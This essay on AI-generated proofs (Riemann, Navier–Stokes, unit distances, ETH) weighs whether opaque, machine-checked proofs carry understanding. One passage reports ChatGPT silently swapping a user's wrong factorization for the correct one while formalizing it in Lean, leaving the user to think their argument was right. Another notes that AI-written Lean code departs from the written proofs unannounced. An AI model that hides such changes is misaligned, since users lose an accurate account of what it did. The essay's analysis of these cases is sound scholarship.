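*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) summarizes a thought experiment from 1999, in which the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true or false. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and they would stop looking if they could simply ask for the answer.

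This is mainly an argument about use, since Rav fears losing the methods. It also depends on a prediction about how people would behave, and there is some evidence against that prediction. Nobody doubted the prime number theorem after 1896, but half a century later Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found a proof that avoids complex analysis. DeMillo and Lipton themselves cite this as an example of how highly mathematicians value an illuminating second proof. An oracle might even help people find proofs, since nobody would waste years trying to prove something false.

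But one case of persistence doesn't show that most people would persist. DeMillo and Lipton also report Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from exploring other routes. His warning is a milder version of Rav's worry and seems more plausible.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a thought experiment by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. He imagines that superintelligent AI systems have written a library containing every possible proof. A human mathematician could read any of the books but could never produce a new proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and start work immediately. He says his own job wouldn't change, because it is to try to understand things.

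Not everyone would be so happy there. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, kirwinhampshire imagines that any theorem you set out to prove already has a hundred wonderful proofs, and asks whether authors would go on writing books if the Library of Babel existed. In such a world you would lose the chance to discover something first or contribute something of your own. Litt cares about understanding, which keeps its value even if someone else got there first. A student who works out why the norms of Gaussian integers multiply understands it just as well as the people who discovered it. The two writers value different things for their own sake, so both could be right.

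Litt's library also differs from Rav's oracle in giving proofs rather than only verdicts, and Litt assumes that people can read them. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, expects AI systems to produce proofs too long and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because they get no more reward from the checker for a readable proof than for an unreadable one. If most of the library's books were like that, its visitors would be little better off than the oracle's, unless someone could rewrite the books.

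### Is correctness what makes a proof valuable?

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system such as Lean's. A proof has epistemic value, in their sense, if it is well suited to what mathematicians need proofs for, which includes much more than justifying belief in a theorem.

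They think correctness isn't enough, for two reasons. First, a correct proof can establish something trivial, or something about structures that have no connection with the rest of mathematics. This doesn't count against the Riemann proof, since everyone finds the hypothesis interesting. The second reason does count against it. They hold that a valuable proof has to help mathematicians understand the structures they study, and that proofs no human can understand "do not contribute to the activity mathematicians are engaged in."

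That goes too far, even by their own account. In the same paragraph they allow that merely knowing whether a theorem is true can be valuable because it helps in proving other things, which is surely part of what mathematicians do. Their argument works better as a claim about proofs than about results: an opaque proof establishes its theorem but doesn't provide the other things mathematicians want from a proof.

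Weatherall and Wolfson's case that correctness isn't necessary is more surprising. They point to incorrect arguments that turned out to be very fruitful, rather than to an accepted proof that nobody could ever formalize, which they doubt exists. In 1895 Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology with a paper full of errors, which he tried to correct in five supplements. He claimed at one point that any three-dimensional space that gives the same result as a sphere on a certain algebraic test must be a sphere. He then found a counterexample and replaced his claim with a more careful one, the Poincaré conjecture. By Weatherall and Wolfson's count, work on that conjecture led to three Fields Medals, plus a fourth that the winner declined along with a million-dollar prize.

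They accept that an incorrect proof can't justify a theorem by itself. Topologists learned a great deal from Poincaré's mistake but could not rely on it, whereas number theorists can rely on Alpöge's archive but at first learned very little from it. The archive is better for someone who needs Miller's bound, but the mistake was much more useful for starting a new field.

The imaginary assistant could make up for the loss of the new techniques and applications that Weatherall and Wolfson discuss. But they also say that a key goal of mathematicians is to understand mathematical structures. If understanding is the goal, that part of the loss is intrinsic, because a mathematician can't come to understand a structure by having an assistant do the work.

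### Is it a proof at all?

De Toffoli and Duede think that a proof must be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share it. They say that for most of history, people had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true before they could prove it, and could then pass those ideas on. In their view, a proof also gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check the argument themselves. On this view, a proof that no human can follow would not be a proof in the full sense, no matter how many programs accept it.

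Not having to rely on other people's word is useful because it protects mathematicians from error and deception, and anyone who reruns a machine check gets much of that protection. A rerun can't provide insight, which people may want for its own sake.

Calling Alpöge's archive something other than a proof wouldn't change what people can do with it. To use a conditional theorem, they need its hypothesis to be true, and a reliable check gives them excellent reason to believe that it is. The name may still matter, because if mathematicians reserve "proof" for arguments that people can understand, they have a reason to keep looking for one after a checker has accepted a theorem, and perhaps to credit whoever finds it.

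Some arguments that seem to be about intrinsic value are about usefulness. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) defends mathematics pursued for its own sake and warns against paying only for theorems, but Park's main reason is practical. A community that insists on understanding trains people who can notice what a model has left out when a bridge collapses or a financial system fails. Park worries that universities will shrink this community through small budget decisions and be unable to rebuild it when they need it. This would be a serious loss, but the assistant could make up for it if it were equally good at noticing what everyone else had missed.

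### Is it worth knowing that something is true?

Someone might reply to all these critics that truth has value whether or not we can grasp the reasons for it. The more useful reading of this reply is that it is good to know a truth, even without knowing why it holds. The reply could also mean that it is good for the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but if the hypothesis is true, it was true long before anyone checked a proof, so a certificate adds nothing to that value.

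Not every truth is equally worth knowing in itself. DeMillo and Lipton compare a machine's solution to a computation of π to the trillionth digit, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to know that digit for its own sake. But people have wondered about the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and many of them wanted to know whether it was true as well as why. If any mathematical fact is worth knowing in itself, this one is a good candidate.

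What a certificate gives also depends on the question. Gamburd recalls that in 1932 the physicist Horace Lamb, then 82, said he hoped for enlightenment in heaven on two matters, one of them the turbulent motion of fluids. Gamburd argues that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe such motion, gave Lamb's answer without anyone having seen why it is true. But Lamb seems to have wanted an explanation rather than a yes or no, and a certificate alone could not have given him one. Riemann's question does have a yes-or-no answer, and number theorists now know it.

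Peter Sarnak, whom Gamburd quotes, anticipated this situation in an article published in August 2026 and thought its effect on mathematics would be "dramatic". Mathematicians would know that statements of great interest to them were true, but not why. A number theorist who has wondered about the hypothesis for forty years now has part of what they wanted, because they know it is true. If understanding it is worthwhile in itself, they will still have to work to understand it themselves, even with an assistant that can answer every question.

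## Whether a machine can supply the missing abilities

There is now some evidence that an assistant could exercise all four abilities on request. Claude suggested the chain of theta lifts behind the Riemann proof, and within five days people had used that chain to rewrite the proof at a small fraction of its original length. If Claude can also extend the main inequality to wider families of L-functions, adapt it to a changed problem, and identify where it fails, a number theorist who needs any of this can ask for it. The abilities would then exist, and it might not matter that no human has them.

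The most serious objection to the argument about lost abilities is that a machine could supply them. On this view, a certificate alone doesn't provide the abilities, but people don't have to rely on the certificate alone. The objection holds only if a machine really has the abilities and people can draw on them by asking questions and judging the answers.

### Can a machine or a group understand?

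If understanding consists of abilities, it is fairly easy to say that a machine can supply the missing ones. Avigad wants to describe mathematical abilities independently of what has them, whether that is a student, an expert, a symbolic algorithm, a neural network or a whole community. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve, and people could describe a program in the same way. Avigad leaves it to computer science and cognitive science to explain how each of these carries out the abilities.

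He thinks an ability involves more than outward performance. Adding long numbers, for example, depends on adding single digits and keeping track of place value, and he wants a theory of understanding to describe such dependencies. A program that had only stored the answer to every sum in a textbook would pass the textbook's test but fail on a sum from outside the book.

*Collective Understanding* (Delarivière, 2020) defends the idea of group understanding, and a 2017 paper by Delarivière and Van Kerkhove explores whether mathematical understanding could be automated. The two later pointed out that historians judge Euclid's understanding by what he did. It would be odd not to judge a program the same way if it did as well on the same problems. Someone who agrees with Zagzebski that understanding requires awareness can still object. But the supposed loss is a loss of abilities, and a machine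 without awareness might still exercise them.

It is less controversial that a group of people can have these abilities collectively, as the classification of finite simple groups showed. A number theorist and Claude might form a small group of this kind, able to do together what the number theorist can't do alone. But for each part of the classification, there was someone who could teach it to another person. A number theorist who loses access to Claude also loses whatever abilities only Claude supplied.

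Access to the model that found a proof is already a practical problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof ran on a model that was not available to the public. Outsiders who wanted to question an AI system about the proof had to use a different one, which, like them, had to work from the published text and code.

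A machine, too, may have some of the four abilities without the others. Shortening the Riemann proof is good evidence that Claude can rework it without changing the theorem. To test the other abilities, someone could ask Claude to predict, before anyone tries the method on wider families of L-functions, which families it covers and at which step it fails for the rest.

### Answers one at a time

A mathematician with a good machine assistant can obtain a generalization without learning to generalize, just as a traveller with a good interpreter can hold a conversation in Japanese without learning the language. This matters only if the mathematician ever needs more than the answers.

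Suppose someone who has seen only the algebraic proof about two squares asks an assistant whether the same thing holds for x² + 2y². The assistant says yes and gives a formula. The next day they ask about x² + 3y², and the day after that about x² + 5y², and each time the answer is yes. Someone who understood norms would not have asked the second question, because they would have seen that the argument works for x² + ny² whatever the whole number n is:

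(a² + nb²)(c² + nd²) = (ac − nbd)² + n(ad + bc)²

A good assistant would probably offer the general formula on the first day, but its user would then just have one more formula and would still have to ask again about three or four squares.

Unlike Rav's oracle, which gives only verdicts, present AI systems also supply proofs. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Enayat (2026) finds constructions and connections to other problems in proofs, and users can get these from AI systems' proofs if they are willing to study the proofs.

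An assistant also makes studying less worthwhile for the individual. In the earlier example, learning about the Gaussian integers saved time for anyone with at least 27 questions. If an assistant cuts the time needed to answer a question without that knowledge from ten minutes to two, learning saves time only after 240 questions. Most people will never have that many. Each may be right not to learn the subject, but if nobody learns it, nobody will notice when the assistant gets something wrong.

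Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, spent a couple of years in graduate school trying to prove a quantum version of a theorem by Ran Raz without AI help. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the struggle taught him a lot of mathematics and, most importantly, that he could solve hard problems. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes a similar view, which compares relying on AI to having machines lift your weights for you at the gym. The comparison fits a student better than an engineer who needs a particular problem solved once. Students can also ask an AI for hints or harder exercises, so it would take experiments on learners to determine how much people learn from answers.

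### What the user has to know

A user needs to know enough to ask the right question and recognise a bad answer. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave ChatGPT this theorem with an incorrect proof, which factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that compiled, but without saying so it had used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is clearly never negative when x ≥ −1.

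The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but a user who saw only that the code compiled could easily have concluded that their own argument was right. Trying x = 0 would have revealed the error, since p(0) = 1 and the wrong factorization gives −1. But the user would have had to think of trying it, or of asking whether the argument was correct.

Users can check some of an assistant's answers with little judgement. If the assistant offers a generalization with a formal proof, the user has to understand the statement, but Lean can check the proof. If it claims that the product of two sums of three squares need not be a sum of three squares, it can give the example 3 · 5 = 15, which anyone can check. Claims that a method can't be extended, or that one lemma is the real reason a theorem holds, are much harder to judge because no checker can verify them.

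An assistant could also help to spot analogous errors that the user doesn't suspect, because it could review every argument a mathematician reads or writes without being asked. AI agents already helped to find the false statements in Masullo's draft. A machine may do this better than most people who understand the proof, since people get tired and don't read everything. Reviewing everything is less helpful for generalizations, because an assistant could produce any number of them and someone would have to decide which were worth having.

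### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best test so far of whether AI can explain an AI proof came from fluid dynamics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure π and viscosity ν, driven by an outside force f, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇π = f and div u = 0

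The first equation balances the fluid's acceleration against friction, pressure and the outside force. The second expresses the assumption that the fluid is incompressible. OpenAI's theorem is that, for every viscosity, some smooth force sets a fluid at rest moving so that its top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its energy stays finite. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that this doesn't settle the version without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

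The proof came as a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote about it later that month, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the full text. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who complained that it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it terribly written. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been using AI to work on related equations, and Gamburd recounts that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of that work to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

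Before the end of September, three specialists proved that OpenAI's construction can't work if the force is real analytic in space (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*). A real analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values in one small ball determine it throughout the surrounding region. A function that is only smooth can be zero throughout one area and start to rise next to it, as OpenAI's force does.

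Constantin and colleagues start from the symmetry of the flow in OpenAI's construction, which is symmetric about an axis in a small core around the point where it breaks down. By a theorem from 1969, if the force were analytic, the velocity would also be analytic at each moment before the breakdown. A velocity that is analytic and symmetric in the core has to be symmetric in the whole surrounding ball. But they prove that a symmetric flow doesn't break down if its speed and derivatives grow no faster than the construction allows, so the force can't be analytic. Zero is an analytic function, so nobody can adapt the construction to the unforced problem just by switching off the force near the singular point.

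This is the kind of knowledge that a certificate was supposed to lack, and the three of them got it without verifying the proof. They state that they "do not claim to have verified the correctness" of OpenAI's construction. They say they used AI most heavily to decipher OpenAI's text. Over several sessions, Claude and ChatGPT helped them extract the properties of the flow they needed, none of which OpenAI had stated in quite that form. They then checked those properties against the text and the Lean code.

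Other AI systems did make an opaque proof more usable within weeks, but for people who already knew what to look for. The central idea came from their own earlier papers on whether fluids can form singularities, and they had written a six-page sketch of the main proof before asking AI to fill in the details. Someone without that background could have used Claude too and never thought to ask about symmetry in the core.

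### Clearer versions on request

People can also ask a machine to explain the whole proof better. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes someone who found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts. One concerned the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. "Lance", presumably Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. The person quoted wonders why OpenAI hadn't thought of that.

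Casey Dunn of Yale asked Claude Fable 5.2 for an interactive introduction to the Riemann hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) begins with a sum a reader could do by hand, shows its terms as blocks laid end to end, and lets the reader switch on primes one by one to see which whole numbers they generate. The teaching is clear, but six of the eight chapters lead up to the hypothesis and only one is about the proof. An AI system can learn from more than a century of good explanations of the zeta function, but there were none of the new estimate when Alpöge released his code.

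That may be one reason for a complaint in Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He finds the grammar and formatting of AI-written mathematics close to flawless, but thinks that it often dwells on trivialities and hurries past, or even obscures, the most interesting and novel parts. It also often lacks an overview to help readers decide whether the argument is worth their time. Gómez-Serrano made much the same complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper a month later.

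Tao expects AI systems to get better at this, but he thinks a proof can be too polished. When human authors find a step difficult, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it shows readers where to slow down. If an AI system removes it along with the typos, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

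Not all friction is useful. Tao was unusually gifted, and other readers of Bourgain may have given up. A system could also mark the difficult steps if asked, but it can't easily report honestly which steps were difficult for it. Tao notes that human authors can help readers by describing their false starts, whereas AI tools are opaque about how they solve problems, especially when a company keeps their workings secret. If Claude wrote only the final text of a proof that another system had found, it would have no false starts to describe.

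### Readable explanations and faithful ones

An AI-written explanation of a proof can easily be readable without being faithful, or the reverse. It is readable if its readers can follow and use it, and faithful if it describes the proof's actual reasoning.

Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind between the two versions of OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the text bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation by using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the text and the code prove different bounds on the effect of pressure, using substantially different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong, and neither discrepancy casts doubt on the theorem.

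They attribute the mismatch to how AI systems usually produce such code. Given a formal statement and a written proof, the system drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the formal proof follows the original reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the system can only succeed by departing from it. Translating the code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

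A Lean proof can depart harmlessly from the written proof and still change what readers learn. Another of their examples is the theorem that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates to make A diagonal, with entries λ₁, λ₂, …, so the trace of A² becomes the sum of their squares. ChatGPT's Lean version instead writes the trace as the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, which are squares because A is symmetric.

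Both proofs are correct and easy to read, but they suggest different generalizations. The first suggests that the result holds whenever the λs, called eigenvalues, are all real. The second suggests that it holds whenever no two entries that mirror each other across the diagonal have opposite signs. Both generalizations are correct, and neither condition implies the other. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 0) meets only the first condition, and the trace of its square is 7. A reader who took the eigenvalue proof for an account of the Lean code would therefore understand the theorem but have a false belief about the code. If they then changed the Lean statement to cover all matrices with real eigenvalues, the old proof would fail, and they wouldn't know why.

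One way to test whether an explanation is readable is to ask readers to name the hardest step, say what happens without a given assumption, and apply the idea to a case the explanation never mentions. This is better than asking whether they found it clear, since people can feel that they understand when they don't. Expert opinion is also useful, though an expert who already knows the answer may not notice what a newcomer will miss. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Tao describes, specialists graded four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems for exposition as well as correctness. Seven problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions.

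To check whether an explanation is faithful, people must compare it with the proof itself. The explanation should link each step to a particular place in the code, as Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, does by mapping 107 Lean declarations. People can then test what the explanation implies. If it implies that a lemma needs four extra derivatives, the code should need four. If it implies that the rest of the proof uses only one estimate, a cut like the two in the atlas can confirm this. AI can help with the comparison. ChatGPT took less than four minutes to describe the mismatch in derivatives, although the researchers had told it which lemma to look at and then worked through the code themselves.

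A complete explanation may be a correct proof even if it is unfaithful, and mathematicians can check it like any other. When an explanation is incomplete, readers rely on the certificate for whatever is missing. For example, Rubinstein's longer guide to the Riemann proof leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved, and the best reason to believe them is that the Lean code proves what they express. If one of them were slightly stronger than the corresponding result in the code, say because it required only four derivatives instead of five, the certificate wouldn't support it. Somebody would then have to prove it separately or make the guide's argument work with the weaker result.

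## Proofs: how long opacity lasts and what it costs

Comparing a guide with 17 million lines of code takes people time, even when AI does most of the reading. In mathematics, much of the burden of an opaque proof is similar work, which people must do to turn a certificate into ideas that others can reuse. The loss is small if this usually takes a few weeks, but it could be serious if it takes decades or nobody does it. We can compare several cases, some much older than today's AI, by how opaque the proof was, how soon somebody simplified it, and what people built on it.

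### Tao's five stages

Tao starts from the obvious goal of problem solving in mathematics, which is to solve as many open problems as possible, and keeps adding what that goal leaves out. He ends with five stages:

1. Generation: a person or an AI system finds a proof.
2. Verification: referees or a proof assistant confirm that it is correct.
3. Exposition: somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
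4. Publication: the community accepts the result, with the help of editors and referees, and begins to use it.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Mathematicians used to be able to aim at finding a proof and get much of the rest along the way, because solving a hard problem usually required a new technique, which other people then learned, taught and found uses for. AI has made finding and verifying proofs much faster without doing the same for the later stages, so Tao predicts a backlog after every stage. Proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, and readable papers faster than volunteers can referee them. There will also be too many published results to work into definitive form. He calls this "proof indigestion"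 and notes that mathematicians had a milder form of it before AI, as proofs grew longer and referees struggled to keep up.

A backlog of proofs can grow even while people get faster at understanding individual ones. If a field receives twenty proofs a month and its specialists can understand only five, the backlog grows by fifteen a month, even if they finish each proof they choose within a week. They will probably choose the famous ones, so we can't infer much about the wait for the others from how quickly a famous theorem is explained.

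Tao thinks canonicalization is the slowest stage and the most valuable. Many applications become feasible only after it, and AI systems learned mathematics from the theories it produced. He would publish a result only if its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge could not have given such a talk in November, but Tao's test is for publication, and posting the code let other people start on the exposition at once.

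### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They showed that a smallest possible map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of more than 1,400 arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to confirm that none of them could occur in such a map.

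This proof was only partly opaque. Anyone could follow the strategy, but nobody could say why that list of arrangements worked, beyond the fact that the computer had checked it. Two decades later Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the original proof, soon gave up, and wrote their own along the same lines with 633 arrangements. Their proof also gave them a faster method for colouring a map. According to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, Georges Gonthier verified the theorem in 2004 in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. He and others later used the tools he developed for this to formalize the odd order theorem, a major result about finite groups.

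Mathematicians also used the four colour theorem itself without waiting for an explanation. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas relied on it to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a broader statement about colouring networks. But fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, every known proof still needs a computer to check hundreds of cases. There may be no shorter explanation, since a simple statement can be true for complicated reasons.

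Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales was not satisfied with that and started a project to formalize the proof. The project finished in 2014.

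Verification was the slow stage for the Kepler conjecture. Specialists understood the plan of the proof well enough but could not check all the calculations. Hales reorganized the proof to prepare it for formalization, and by 2012 he had used the same methods to prove two related conjectures about packings. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that older formalizations like this one took a lot of expert work, including writing specifications and building libraries. People had to understand each part well enough to formalize it, and some of the benefit came from that work. An AI system can now produce the code without anyone doing that work.

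### Points one unit apart

Some AI proofs are barely opaque. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro one of Paul Erdős's problems about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for sixty years. The model proved the result in less than a page, using an approach they had not tried. Jared Lichtman of Stanford called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs.

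A harder case followed in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. For example, if neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance 1, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², and each pair of steps can be taken in either order and with either sign. By using numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, Erdős got about n^(1+c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c, where the extra exponent c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of unit distances stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

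On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The same month, nine mathematicians published what they call a "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized" version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They explain that Erdős's grid is made of Gaussian integers, and its unit distances correspond to fractions of magnitude 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. For a given denominator, there are too few of these fractions to exceed the conjectured bound. The model's new step was to replace the Gaussian integers with a sequence of ever larger number systems.

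Each of these systems forms a grid in a space with f complex coordinates, where f is 1 for the Gaussian integers. A suitable piece of the grid has n points, where n is at most B^f, and on average each point differs from at least A^f others by an element of magnitude 1. Here A and B are constants greater than 1. Keeping only one coordinate puts the points in the plane and preserves those unit distances. The average number of neighbours at distance 1 is therefore at least n^δ, with δ = log A / log B. Because δ is positive and doesn't shrink as n grows, the conjecture is false.

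To keep A and B fixed, the model's proof used a sequence of growing number systems whose grids do not become too sparse. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such sequences exist. The proof also used many ordinary primes that split into factors in every system of the sequence, as 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) in the Gaussian integers. Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that one such prime is enough. He and his colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also stated one main lemma more generally than they needed, to help anyone who wanted to modify the method, and described the only kind of number system in which it can be useful.

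These are some of the abilities that a certificate alone supposedly doesn't give people, yet they had them almost immediately and quickly used them. The example that Alon and colleagues worked out gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, but Sawin soon reached 1.014114. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that figure and adds an old attempt to lower the best upper bound, n^(4/3). Senger had got stuck on it years earlier and released it because people were interested again. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion of the best exponent that began the day after OpenAI's announcement.

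The proof was readable prose from the start, and the formal versions came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version that is 14,831 lines long, less than half the length of another team's. Both versions assume the same two older theorems without proving them.

The nine also knew most of the ingredients, an advantage that those who opened the Riemann archive lacked. Mathematicians had used similar sequences of number systems to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. The combination was new, but most experts had probably believed the conjecture and so had little reason to look for it. The published fragment of the model's reasoning includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look," a hint that a colleague might have given.

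### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The next case concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three parts, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, there are 2^n possible assignments. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

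On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it. The algorithm takes about 2^(n · log log n / √log n) steps, apart from a constant in the exponent. The fraction tends to zero, so the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for any positive c, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and falls to ½ only when n reaches 2^256, roughly 10^77.

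An internal Claude model at Anthropic had found a similar algorithm ten days earlier without human input. The online repository hosting Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper mainly AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts", although Anthropic's researchers had worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's paper came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound.

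By 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow praises them for aiming at simplicity instead of the best bound, and recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an "elementary and self-contained" proof in 18 pages. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), Mazor and Pass say that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, but that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and turning sketches into proofs.

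People also quickly found where the result stops applying. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural way to express "connected" in 3-SAT takes about n log n variables. With that many variables, OpenAI's bound has an exponent of about n · √log n · log log n, which is larger than n, so the algorithm would be slower than trying every possibility.

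In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider found another kind of limit. Using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, he calculated that the version of the algorithm achieving the stated bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so nobody will ever run the part that avoids exhaustive search. OpenAI's paper doesn't mention this number. Szeider calculated it without judging whether the proof was correct, but he couldn't have done so from the theorem alone.

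### Repairing the theorems that depended on it

Computer scientists had proved hundreds, perhaps thousands, of results of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true, then this problem takes at least this long". All of these results lost their support in October. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most can regain it with a small concession.

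They replace ETH with a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In the form easiest to use here, the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this, because n · log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) however small ε is.

A typical old proof converts 3-SAT into another problem. For example, one conversion turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into the problem of deciding whether a flat network of size about s² has a route that visits every point once. If an algorithm could decide this for a network of size N in 2^(N^(½−ε)) steps, it could be used to solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^(1−2ε)) steps, which would contradict the older hypothesis. Under ETH, the same conversion ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √N, which is only a slightly stronger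 result.

Many theorems could be repaired at once because their proofs had the same structure. None of the conversions depended on ETH, and their authors had stated how much each one enlarges the problem. Brunner and colleagues needed little else from the old papers. In a few cases the original proof had used extra arguments to get a sharper bound, so Brunner and colleagues had to use different conversions and accept a weaker result.

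If the paper had given only certificates for its final "if ETH" statements, somebody would have had to extract the conversions one at a time. But a certificate for each conversion, with its size stated, would have been nearly as useful as an explanation. How easily someone can reuse a formal proof depends heavily on which intermediate statements its author chose to make available.

### Sphere packing and the discarded code

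In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in eight dimensions. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that a function with certain properties would settle the question, and Viazovska constructed one. Specialists could easily reuse her proof, and within a week she and four colleagues, including Cohn, had adapted it to 24 dimensions.

Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes how Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, decided to formalize her results. Their team split the eight-dimensional proof into small tasks and published them so that other Lean users could contribute. The start-up Math, Inc. then tried its AI system, Gauss, on the proof, and Gauss finished the formalization. Gauss also formalized the 24-dimensional proof, given only the paper, in about 120,000 lines of Lean. The two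 formalizations total about 200,000 lines. Hariharan's team, who had planned to leave part of the work for a student's thesis, were "to say the least, very surprised".

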